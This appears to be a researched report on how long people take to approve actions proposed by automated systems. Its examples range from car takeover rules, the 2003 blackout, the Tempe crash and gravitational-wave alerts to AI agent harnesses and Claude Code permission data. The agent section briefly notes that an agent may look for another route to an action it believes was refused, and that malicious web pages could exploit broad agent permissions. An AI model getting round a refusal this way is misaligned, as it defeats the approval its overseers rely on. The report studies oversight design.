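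For events that the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation works backwards from the deadline. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation covers, a car travels 361 meters in ten seconds. It needs another 163 meters to stop if it brakes at 4 meters per second squared, the most it should normally aim for during the maneuver. The request must therefore begin at least 524 meters, or about 19 seconds, before the event:

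361 m + 163 m = 524 m

With gentler braking, it would have to begin earlier. This is the same kind of subtraction used to calculate the drone's approval deadline, but it also leaves time for a safe default.

An unexpected obstacle may leave the driver no time to take over. The car must request a takeover as soon as it detects the obstacle, but at 130 km/h its sensors only have to see 150 meters ahead, a distance the car would cover in 4.2 seconds. The car therefore has to be able to brake for the obstacle by itself, and the regulation requires an emergency maneuver when a collision is imminent.

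The regulation also distinguishes between a fast response and a good one. If the driver only takes hold of the steering wheel, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive before it hands over control. It can do this by checking that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or has turned their head toward the driving task. The driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The attention checks detect where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver has understood the danger.

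The car also has to monitor the driver before making a request. It treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car must give a distinctive warning and, if the driver still does not react, a takeover request within 15 seconds. The flood drone, by contrast, sends its request with no information on whether the operator is at her desk.

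The four- and ten-second timings come from a version that took effect in January 2023 and raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. WP.29, the UN forum for harmonizing vehicle regulations, introduced it in its *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022). The timings appear to be unchanged since then, because the next four supplements concern other matters, such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, according to their published summaries.

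A newer regulation may eventually replace these timings for some cars. WP.29 approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). WP.29's *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), which a working group sent for a vote that month, would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157. WP.29's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) gives the new regulation the number 185 and lists changes to what the car must do as a fallback, so the older timings may not apply under both regulations.

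### False alarms and too many alerts

People can learn to ignore alerts that rarely matter. Einhäuser and colleagues note that users may switch off annoying signals or consistently ignore them. Their experiment could not measure this because every alert was genuine and participants had to answer it before continuing. In an experiment by Itoh and colleagues, occasional errors tended to reduce people's trust in automation, which suggests one way false alarms could slow responses.

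A calculation shows how this could affect alerts about deadline shifts. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 open requests have a real shift. A sensitive detector finds 95% of the real shifts but also sends a false alert for 5% of the other requests, for example because a forecast changes briefly. A more selective detector finds only 80% of the real shifts but sends a false alert for only 1% of the other requests.

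| | Sensitive detector | Selective detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real shifts detected | 19 | 16 |
| False alerts | 49 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 28% | 62% |
| Real shifts acted on if the operator answers every alert | 19 | 16 |
| Real shifts acted on if she answers only as often as alerts are real | 5 | 10 |

The sensitive detector is better if the operator always responds. But if she responds to only 28% of its alerts because only 28% are real, and she can't tell which are real, she will act on about 5 of the 19 real shifts. The selective detector finds fewer shifts but leads her to act on twice as many. These response rates are assumptions, so a designer would have to measure how real operators respond before choosing a detector.

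False alerts also take time from operators who answer all of them. If an operator needs 30 seconds to find her place again after each alert, she will lose 34 minutes to the sensitive detector's 68 alerts and 13 minutes to the selective detector's 26.

Genuine alerts can also cause problems. In 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart after takeoff from Singapore, damaging many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier and colleagues describe how the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to many alerts, which often directed them to repeat the same actions. The crew eventually set the remaining instructions aside and worked out which systems still functioned, which helped them plan a successful landing.

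The Qantas crew had good reasons for disregarding alerts that were technically correct. The alerting system did not take account of the overall situation, so it could not adapt its instructions. If a storm shortened the deadlines of six flood drones at once, six accurate alerts could still fail to show the operator which route to review first. The queue of requests would grow while she worked that out.

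### When an open request becomes urgent

None of these sound, vibration or screen experiments tested what happens when the deadline of an open request moves earlier. Participants judged separate signals or received alerts that introduced a new task, so the evidence about deadline shifts is indirect.

Escalation in an automated car is closer to a deadline shift, because the driver has already received the request. But the car escalates because four seconds have passed, whereas a deadline shift makes an answer more urgent because something in the world has changed.

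Regulation 157 covers one sudden change of this kind. If a severe failure occurs, say, three seconds after a takeover request, the car may start its minimum-risk maneuver at once instead of waiting until ten seconds have passed, and the signal must then change to emphasize urgency. The car also starts to slow down, which makes it safer even if the driver misses the new signal. An operator who must consent before a drone can act depends much more on the alert.

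The findings about new alerts may not apply to a changed deadline. In the experiment by Einhäuser and colleagues, a strong frame helped by drawing people's eyes to a new place but did harm once they were looking there. The flood operator is already looking at the route when the deadline changes, so a flashing frame around the map would help little and could distract her. A short tone and a clear statement of the new deadline might work better, but an experiment would need to test this.

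The driving research suggests that telling the flood operator the new deadline would help. Drivers respond faster in more urgent situations, perhaps partly because they can see that they have less time. The operator can't see the gusts approaching, so her motivation to hurry depends on the screen, which still shows three minutes at 14:02.

Research on autonomous ships identifies a similar problem. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies and found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Some operators on shore stand by until a ship's system requests their help, and may then have to understand the situation and respond at short notice. The reviewers suggest a display that estimates the operator's state in real time and adjusts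 how much it explains, to prevent overload and make takeovers more timely. The proposal is a framework for future systems, so the review does not show how much faster or better operators would respond with such a display.

A direct test could use the flood operator's task. Participants would review routes labelled with a five-minute deadline, and some deadlines would shorten to two minutes during the review. One group would see only the label change. A second would also hear a tone, and a third would hear the tone and see a message such as "Route 3: decide within 70 seconds". The experimenters would plant faults in some routes and count late approvals, approvals of faulty routes and rejections of sound ones. They would also need trials in which the deadline did not change, because an alert that makes people rush every request would otherwise look like a success.

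## Accidents and operating records

Accident investigators have to work out the deadline from recordings, whereas experimenters can set one and count who misses it. The people involved in an accident may not have known there was a deadline. The North American blackout of 2003 and a fatal test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 both left enough evidence to work out the deadline.

Neither accident involved a formal approval request, so the two cases can show how a situation becomes urgent without the person in charge knowing, but not how people respond to a request. Records of gravitational-wave alerts are better evidence about approval, because people once had to approve every alert before astronomers received it.

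### The 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, problems on the network of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, spread to eight northeastern states and Canada. The first clock time below comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, and the rest come from BTW Media's summary of the official investigation.

| Time | What changed | What the operators had to go on |
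|---|---|---|
| 13:13 | Voltages were low | An operator was already concerned and asked for voltage support |
| About 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm and logging function failed | They could no longer rely on alarms |
| 15:05:41 | A tree caused the first loss of a 345-kilovolt line | The alarm function was still out of action |
| The next hour | More lines failed, voltage fell and power shifted to other lines | FirstEnergy did not understand that its system was deteriorating |
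| About 16:05 | The failures became an uncontrollable regional cascade | Local action could no longer contain the problem |

The network was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05, so the alarm failure had no visible consequences for about 50 minutes. When no alarms are sounding, a control room looks much the same whether the network is healthy or the alarm system has stopped working.

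Dispatchers also had reason to think the afternoon was fairly normal. They told investigators that voltages were low but in line with past values. Another monitoring tool, meant to update its data every five minutes, was not working because a technician had not restored it properly after servicing. The analyst went to lunch believing that it worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

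An effective action was available for at least part of that last hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported the final investigation's finding that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. The operators would have had to decide some time before 16:05 to leave enough time to carry this out. Investigators criticized the company for failing to react to a line failure within 30 minutes. If it had reacted within 30 minutes of the first tree-caused failure, it would have done so by 15:36, about half an hour before the cascade.

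The blackout therefore resembles the flood operator's silent deadline shift in that people had time to act but did not know they needed to. It is weaker evidence of what they would have done with a formal proposal. If software had asked an operator at 15:30 to approve disconnecting part of Cleveland, he would have had to accept a certain outage for thousands of customers to prevent a larger blackout that might never happen. He could have understood the deadline and still hesitated until it passed.

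The failed alarm was only part of the explanation. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the council that set the industry's reliability standards, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames decisions and failures to act by people and organizations. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable and gave first priority to making the reliability rules mandatory. A working alarm would have given operators a better chance, but this case can't establish that it would have been enough to prevent the blackout.

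### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself in a test by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber relied on one operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, combined the car's data with video of the operator to reconstruct the last few seconds.

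| Seconds before impact | What the software had worked out | What the operator was doing or hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected an object, which the software classified as a vehicle outside the SUV's path | She had just looked down toward her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, still outside the SUV's path | She was looking down and heard no alert |
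| 1.5 | An unknown object was partly in the SUV's lane, and the software planned to steer around it | No alert |
| 1.2 | A bicycle was fully in the SUV's path and steering around it was no longer possible. The software suppressed braking for one second | No alert. She looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | The suppression ended, and the software planned to slow down gradually | An alert sounded |
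| 0.02 | The software disengaged | She took hold of the steering wheel |

The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognize a hazard, so it had none to report to the operator at that point. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded the object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept failing to predict that the pedestrian would walk into the SUV's path.

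Of the 5.4 seconds between detection and alert, 4.4 passed before the software recognized an emergency. The last second was a delay that Uber had added so that false alarms would not make the car brake or swerve violently. It worked like a timeout, during which the software checked the hazard again and the operator could take over, but nothing told her that it had begun.

### When was it too late to brake?

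The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully about two seconds before impact would have stopped in time. Braking could probably have started later and still prevented the collision. The SUV needed 2.1 seconds to stop, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. At the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the software recognized the emergency. Police tests suggest that it could have slowed at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity, which would have stopped it from 43 mph in about 68 feet.

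Immediate full braking 1.2 seconds before impact might have stopped the SUV with about five feet to spare, but a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up that margin. The software limited its own braking to 0.71 g. Stopping at that limit would have taken at least 87 feet, so the software could no longer stop the SUV in time. Because it braked hard only when this would prevent a collision, it did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

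If the operator took one second to respond to an alert, it would have had to sound at least 2.2 seconds before impact for her to stop the SUV. The software did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Removing the deliberate delay would therefore have given her only about 0.2 seconds of braking, enough to slow the SUV by roughly 4 mph.

Slowing the SUV, even without stopping it, could have prevented the collision. The Volvo's standard safety system could warn the driver and brake automatically, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving, because the companies expected the two systems' radars to interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. The SUV avoided her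 in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The approval deadline in a system like this would therefore depend on whether a person or the system brakes, and on whether the goal is to stop in time or to reduce the harm. Automatic braking can still stop the car in time well after it is too late to alert a person. Even when it is too late for either to stop the car in time, braking can still reduce the harm.

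The late alert only partly explains the crash. The operator was streaming a television show and had looked down for about a third of the time the SUV was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. This operator looked up before the alert sounded and took the wheel 0.18 seconds after it, so she may have been reacting to what she saw. The NTSB also faulted the company, which rarely checked video of its operators and had stopped assigning a second person to each car about five months before the crash.

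After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed and to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also phased out the one-second delay and kept Volvo's safety system on. These changes addressed late recognition and late action as well as the late alert. But the case provides no evidence of how carefully or quickly the operator would have considered a proposal to brake.

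### When people had to approve every alert

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as collisions between black holes or neutron stars. LIGO has two detectors for them in the United States, and Virgo has one in Italy. When their software finds a likely signal, astronomers want to know where in the sky to look for light from the same event. The software identified a candidate, and people decided whether to send an alert. This resembles management by consent, although the software is not an AI agent that plans its own actions.

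*Low-Latency Gravitational Wave Alerts for Multi-Messenger Astronomy* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure for approving candidate gravitational wave signals during the second observing run, from November 2016 to August 2017. Staff at the detectors had one minute to check for disturbances such as thunderstorms or passing trucks. Experts then met on a call to examine the data and decide whether to approve the candidate. If they did, they chose a map of its likely position and released it to partner astronomers.

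An internal notice was ready within about one to three minutes of an event, but astronomers outside the collaborations had to wait for approval. For the 14 alerts in that run, the wait ranged from 22 minutes to 16 hours, with a median of 40 minutes.

People caused only part of this delay. In three of the five slowest cases, the candidate entered the shared database 4 to 12 hours after the event. In the other two, producing the sky map caused the delay. The remaining nine alerts took 22 to 67 minutes, with a median of 27. Their candidates had all reached the database within six minutes, and most of the wait came while people were checking the candidate and preparing the notice.

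Experts checking the candidates rejected about half of them, mostly because of bursts of noise in the detectors. They also recovered two real events that the automated procedures would have missed, one of them during routine maintenance at a detector.

However, approval did not make the alerts reliable. Later analysis confirmed only six of the 14. The collaborations retracted one, and the other seven were of no further interest. The threshold allowed each of five search programs about one false alarm every two months, so about ten would be expected over the run's 118 days of usable data. Experts could often recognize a fault in a detector, but chance patterns in ordinary noise may have been much harder to spot.

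### An alert that came before a useful map

On August 17, 2017, the detectors recorded a collision between two neutron stars. This event, the most famous of the run, shows why the time of the first notice is not always the time that matters.

| Time after the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 seconds | Satellites detected a burst of gamma rays |
| 6 minutes | The candidate entered the database |
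| 27 minutes | Partner astronomers received the first notice, with a map too broad to direct most telescopes |
| 5 hours | They received a much more precise map |
| Several days | Astronomers discovered X-rays and radio waves from the same place |

A burst of noise at one LIGO detector had made the software reject that detector's data, so the first map relied on the other LIGO detector alone. The area with a 90% chance of containing the source covered more than 24,000 square degrees, over half of the sky. After analysts removed the noise and combined data from all three detectors, the area shrank to 31 square degrees. Approving the first notice 20 minutes sooner would have been little help to astronomers using a telescope that could see only a small patch of sky.

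How long an alert stayed useful depended on the observation. The gamma-ray burst came too early for any alert to direct a telescope toward it. Sending the alert half an hour sooner could still help a search for the first visible light, but it would hardly matter to a radio search that found nothing until days later.

### Sending first and retracting later

For the third run, in 2019 and 2020, the collaborations stopped requiring human approval before the first notice. Software sent a preliminary notice automatically, and people checked the candidate afterwards. *GRANDMA Observations of Advanced LIGO's and Advanced Virgo's Third Observational Campaign* (2020) gives the intended schedule: a preliminary notice within 5 minutes, a vetted one within 30 minutes, and an update after two to four days. *GWTC-3* (2021) reports that checking and sending the vetted notice took a median of about 30 minutes.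 People were no faster than in the more straightforward cases of the previous run, but astronomers no longer had to wait for them before receiving a first notice.

| Observing run | Human check | First notice to astronomers | What people later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2016–17 | Before the first notice | After 22 to 963 minutes | 1 of 14 alerts retracted, and 7 more not confirmed |
| Third, 2019–20 | After the first notice | Within a few minutes | 24 of 80 alerts retracted |
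| Fourth, 2023–25 | After the first notice | After about 30 seconds | 17 of 271 significant candidates |

*Virgo Detector Characterization and Data Quality* (2022) reports 24 retractions in the third run, 8 in the first part and 16 in the second. One retraction took about 80 minutes, partly because of a problem with the network that distributes the notices. A system that relies on retracting mistaken notices needs a reliable way to deliver the retractions.

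The figures for the fourth run come from *GstLAL O4 Online Results* (Adhicary, Baral and colleagues, 2026). One of the 17 rejected candidates never led to a significant public alert, so people had to withdraw slightly fewer than 17 alerts. Experts still found problems that the software had missed. In one rejected case, the signal was five times as strong in one LIGO detector as in the other, and the detector with the stronger signal also showed a feature that looked like noise.

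The rejection rate fell from 30% in the third run to 6% in the fourth, but people were judging different candidates and the standard for a significant alert had become stricter, so the two rates don't show whether people got better at checking. In the third run, the software could send an alert for a collision if noise would produce an equally convincing candidate no more than once every two months. For part of the fourth, the limit for a significant alert was once every six months. The second run's single retraction is not directly comparable either, because people had already rejected about half of the candidates before astronomers were told about them.

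Retraction was probably an acceptable substitute for prior approval because a false alert does limited and mostly temporary harm, while light that fades before anybody looks can't be observed later. An astronomer who follows a false alert may lose some observing time, but can turn the telescope back when the retraction arrives.

As a rough estimate, if automatic notices arrived after 5 minutes and the human decision after 30, the notices gave astronomers about 25 extra minutes to observe each of the 56 events whose alerts stood. Astronomers also received 24 false alerts, each of which might mislead them for about 25 minutes. Sending the notices early was beneficial overall if time gained on a real event matters more than the same amount of time wasted on a false one. Each team could also choose whether to respond, because the notices included an estimate of how often noise would produce a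 similar candidate.

False alerts still took up astronomers' attention. In the third run, candidates led to 1,513 written messages among astronomers, 44% of all those sent on the network during that time. With many more false alerts, teams might have stopped responding.

The exchange would be much worse for the flood drone, because withdrawing permission once it is over the water cannot return it to its starting point. Disconnecting part of Cleveland falls between the two, since engineers could restore the power later but could not undo an injury that happened during the outage.

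### What accident records leave out

Accident investigators start with harm and work backwards. When an operator approves a route in time and the flight is ordinary, nobody has a reason to investigate. A request that expires harmlessly may leave even less evidence. For example, if a storm turns away or a boat rescues a family before the operator responds, the software may remove the old request from the screen.

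The Tempe report describes two events that would normally have gone unnoticed and are public only because someone died later in the trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the same operator that its automated driving was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Several minutes before that, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, but the lapse had no consequences.

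This makes it impossible to calculate the rate of late approvals from accidents alone. Suppose two organizations each have two accidents after late approvals, and 2% of late approvals lead to an accident.

| | Organization A | Organization B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval requests | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Late approvals | 100 | 100 |
| Accidents | 2 | 2 |
| Share of approvals that were late | 1% | 10% |

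A and B have similar accident records, but B's operators are late ten times as often. If A's surroundings were safer, so that only 0.2% of its late approvals caused an accident, A could have 1,000 late approvals, the same rate as B, and still report only two accidents. An investigator would need to know the number of requests and the outcome of the harmless ones to tell these possibilities apart.

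Accident reports can also make a deadline look more obvious than it was. The tables for Ohio and Tempe list the important events in order and omit most of what else was happening. Nobody in FirstEnergy's control room knew at the time that 16:05 was the deadline. Investigators already knew the outcome when they calculated the last useful moments, while an operator has to judge which of many possible problems deserves attention.

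Neither accident involved the AI agents that organizations used in 2025 and 2026, and the alert record concerns specialized search software. These cases therefore cannot show how often people approve AI proposals too late in today's emergency response, power grids, cyber defense or military planning. Even having no published accidents in those fields would not show that people usually answer in time, because some organizations have reason to keep such records confidential and many late approvals may do no visible harm.

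Unlike most organizations, gravitational-wave researchers can keep their data and search it again later with better methods, so they can count both false alerts and real events that the first search underrated. For the first part of the fourth run, Adhicary and colleagues list nine events in the final catalog that the software had not marked as significant at the time. The flood rescuers cannot check their decision this way. If the drone's request expires and a boat reaches the family, nobody will learn whether the drone would have crossed safely.

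## What current AI agents do when nobody answers

There are few public records of accidents involving today's AI agents, but the companies that make the software publish documentation on how an agent waits for approval and what happens if none comes. Much of this documentation includes example code, and readers can easily mistake a number in an example for the product's default.

### How an agent pauses and resumes

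A language model only produces text. To delete a file, it writes a *tool call*, which is a request to use a tool, and a program around the model decides whether to carry it out. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program the *harness*. The harness sends messages to the model, runs the tools, stores the conversation and asks the user for permission.

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a guide from a company whose software runs long tasks, uses the example of an agent that a user has told to delete all test data from a company's live database:

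1. The model analyzes the user's instruction and proposes an action.
2. If the action is risky, the program gives the request an identifier and notifies a person.
3. The program stops and waits for a message containing the decision.
4. When a decision arrives, the program checks that its identifier matches the open request.
5. The program carries out the action if the person approved it. It cancels the action if the person rejected it or the time ran out.

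The identifier matters when several requests are open. Joshi describes a simpler design that stores only the current request, so a person's answer can apply to a request they never saw.

While the program waits, the agent uses no computing power, so a wait of several days costs almost nothing. But a paused agent can't detect changes. If a colleague starts using the test data during the wait and it becomes important, the agent won't detect this before the approval arrives unless another program is monitoring for changes.

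How well a request survives a restart depends on where the software keeps it. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents with its Claude models, the developer's program can wait indefinitely for an answer, but only while it keeps running. If the person may take longer than that, the developer can defer the decision, in which case the program exits and later resumes from a saved session.

Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* documents a similar change in Airflow, an open-source task scheduler. In versions 3.1 and 3.2, a task waiting for a reviewer kept running and checked for an answer every ten seconds by default. From version 3.3 on, a waiting task releases its place on the machine and starts again when the answer arrives.

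A restart can also cause an agent to treat an unanswered request as a refusal. Joshi describes harnesses that answer an open request with "cancel" as they shut down, then interpret this as the person's decision when they start again. The model may then look for another way to carry out the supposedly refused action. Joshi's own harness, a desktop program called Crewroom, is meant to mark such a request as expired and tell the model that nobody refused it.

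### Product defaults and example values

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes example code that waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense. Developers would often come across this limit there, and they can change it to 30 minutes or an hour. The product itself can hold a request for months or years.

| Software | How long it waits | Reminder | At the timeout | After a restart |
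|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Without limit if the developer wishes. The example sets 5 minutes | Not in the example | The example cancels the action | The timer keeps its place |
| Cloudflare | Months or years. The example sets 7 days | The example schedules one after 4 hours and escalation after 24 | The example reports an error and stops | The wait continues |
| Apache Airflow, version 3.3 or later | Without limit if the timeout is set to "None". The examples set 30 minutes and 4 hours | Open reviews appear on a page of required actions | The task fails, and may then run again | The waiting task does not depend on a running worker |
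| Anthropic's agent toolkit | Without limit | The developer can connect one | No timeout unless the developer adds one | The agent resumes if the developer deferred the decision |

Temporal's example has the same five-minute timeout that Electric Elves once used, but it cancels the action where Friday acted alone.

When the wait for approval times out, Cloudflare's example reports that it is "escalating to manager" and then stops with an error, without contacting a manager. Its separate reminder and escalation functions only write a line in a log. A developer who copied the example would need to add code to notify people, or the system would record escalations without sending them.

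Airflow's timeout covers the whole review, including the time the agent spends rewriting its work. If a reviewer has 30 minutes and the agent takes 20 to make a requested change, only 10 remain for reading both versions. With this feature, the reviewer checks the agent's finished output, such as a sales summary, but does not approve each tool call beforehand.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, treats an approval process without a timeout or escalation as a design mistake, because the agent stalls when the reviewer is away. It recommends asking a second reviewer, escalating to management or falling back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. Blocking is safe when the agent has asked to delete data, but if the flood drone's action is blocked, a family stays stranded on a roof.

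Coding agents usually work alongside a user, but the user may be away when the agent needs an answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a permission request in the terminal triggers a notification event after about six seconds without an answer. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, users can connect this event to a desktop alert by editing a settings file. A user who hasn't done so could miss the request while looking at another window.

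Claude Code treats clarifying questions differently from permission requests. Tsukuboshi explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* that by default it waits indefinitely for an answer to a multiple-choice question. If the user sets a time limit and doesn't answer in time, it continues with whichever option was already selected. Earlier versions continued by default. Continuing without an answer is management by exception for the question, although the agent may still need permission for what it does next.

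There is less evidence about two competing coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. In *Fire a Hook when Agent waits for command/tool approval*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes building a desk light that shows when an agent needs attention. The user reports that the light works with Claude Code and Codex but cannot detect when Cursor's agent is waiting for approval. This is one user's experience with notifications and does not establish how long Codex or Cursor waits.

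*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares products' approval requests on six dimensions, including what triggers a request, which answers a person can give and how much information they see. Some products let a person edit the action before approving it, and others let them attach comments. None of the six dimensions covers how long an approval stays useful, which suggests that the field has mostly treated approval as a question of what people see and how often.

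### Waiting without a limit

Joshi sets out three ways a harness can handle an unanswered request. It can refuse the request after a timeout, so the work doesn't stall but the software decides for the person. It can wait indefinitely, which leaves the decision to the person but may stop the work for good. Or it can wait indefinitely and send one reminder.

Joshi tested ten other harnesses by hand. He could tell how five of them handled this choice, and four of those waited indefinitely. This fits the documentation for Anthropic's toolkit, but it is weak evidence about products in general. The finding rests on his recollection, and he did not record the harnesses' versions or dates. He also does not name them, so nobody can repeat the tests or check whether the products have changed.

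The paper favors waiting. One of its rules for every harness is that software must never answer a request automatically while the harness is running, which would exclude the first of the three options. The rule protects people from having a decision made in their name but doesn't prevent late approval, because someone can still approve a request that never closes, even when the action is no longer useful.

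For runs that nobody is watching, such as a task scheduled for 3 a.m., Joshi proposes instead that the harness immediately refuse anything that needs approval and tell the model that nobody is there. Otherwise the request would wait forever, or the agent would need broad permissions that a malicious web page could exploit. The drawback is that people have to redesign automatic tasks so that they never need approval.

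Joshi's rule depends on who started the work. If a person typed the instruction, the harness treats the run as watched, even if that person left a minute later. The rule has no equivalent of the driver checks in UN Regulation 157, so it would not help when a user starts a long task and goes to lunch.

Joshi says he believes the rule for unwatched runs but has not fully tested it. The rule held when he assessed his own harness, Crewroom, but he did the assessment alone. Crewroom met only 11 of the 30 items on his checklist, failed 14 and had no test result for 5.

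### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and reject the other 3%. These shares add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out requests that nobody answered. Anthropic gives no response times with these figures.

An approval rate alone therefore does not show how well approval works when time is short. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests and users answer 900 of them. They approve 873, or 97% of those they answer, but 50 of the approvals arrive after the deadline. Only 823 of the 1,000 requests, or 82%, are approved in time.

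Most permission requests probably concern routine commands, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Of these people, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after the person had seen 50 or more requests.

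Participants worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so some may have been less careful. This explains the decline during a session less well, because the environment did not change. The decline fits the idea that people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so people can disagree with the agent when a proposal seems worth reading. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so this figure does not measure how well they detect danger.

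Anthropic used these results to argue for *auto mode*, in which a second AI system checks each action and the user sees far fewer requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and the comparison does not show how often auto mode blocks safe commands because it covered only dangerous ones. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

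Claude Code's auto mode runs most actions without waiting for the user, but it returns to asking after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic promotes auto mode for tasks that run for hours, so a task may end up waiting for a user who has left and doesn't expect a request.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 130 of 203 developers (64%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often.

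Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that time pressure affected how closely people checked an agent, as did trust, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. They recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may approve because they are tired of answering.

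### How long people take

The best recent measurements of response time come from *pull requests*, in which a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to shared code. The change takes effect only if somebody *merges* (accepts) it. This is a form of management by consent, although pull requests seldom have a deadline of a few minutes.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in 2025, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

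| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median time from pull request to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

People approved more often and took more than three times as long. Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten stages of experience and found that comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the first stage to 0.79 in the last. They suggest that reviews took longer because requests waited longer in a queue, and that reviewers then gave them less attention.

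The agents' code may also have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, but they found that approval of human programmers' pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents tried to make software run faster. The ones that people merged took a median of 1.2 hours, and the rejected ones took 24.3 hours. About 6% of the merged changes waited more than a week, and other changes to the code could have made some of them outdated by then.

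This study also provides some rare data on unanswered requests. Devin, one of the agents, closes its own pull requests after a period of inactivity. It closed 37 this way, about 8% of the study's 480 rejections, and often no person had replied. A system that records these closures as rejections would log decisions that nobody made, and the response times for them would only measure how long Devin was programmed to wait.

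Neither study shows how quickly people answer a permission request that interrupts their work, or how many such requests expire. A company that runs a coding agent could calculate both from its logs if it recorded when each request appeared, when the person answered and how the request ended. AWS recommends recording the two times, the decision and any escalation.

### Asking people for their reasons

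One response to careless approval is to make approval harder to give. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using AI agents weakens the attention and skill people need to supervise them. Among many remedies, they propose *reasoning probes*, questions that appear before an important decision. Their examples include asking the person what assumption the approval rests on and what evidence would change their mind.

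They also propose that people should sometimes record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them. The drone's operator could mark a safe crossing on the map before seeing the drone's route. That would probably take her longer than answering a question about a route she could already see.

This position paper argues for these methods but does not test how many errors they prevent or how much time they take. It draws on earlier research in which similar interventions encouraged people to think more analytically, and it acknowledges that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. In its summary of the paper, the Polish science website Kopalnia Wiedzy lists delay among the drawbacks and questions whether people will always have time for the check.

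The earlier example of faulty routes shows the harm the delay could do. The operator found 40% of the faults in a quick look of 90 seconds, which was worth 4.4 on average. Suppose that writing a reason takes another 45 seconds and makes the operator notice 60% of the faults. These figures are invented.

| | Two minutes available | Five minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| Quick look | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Quick look and a written reason | 0 | 5.6 |

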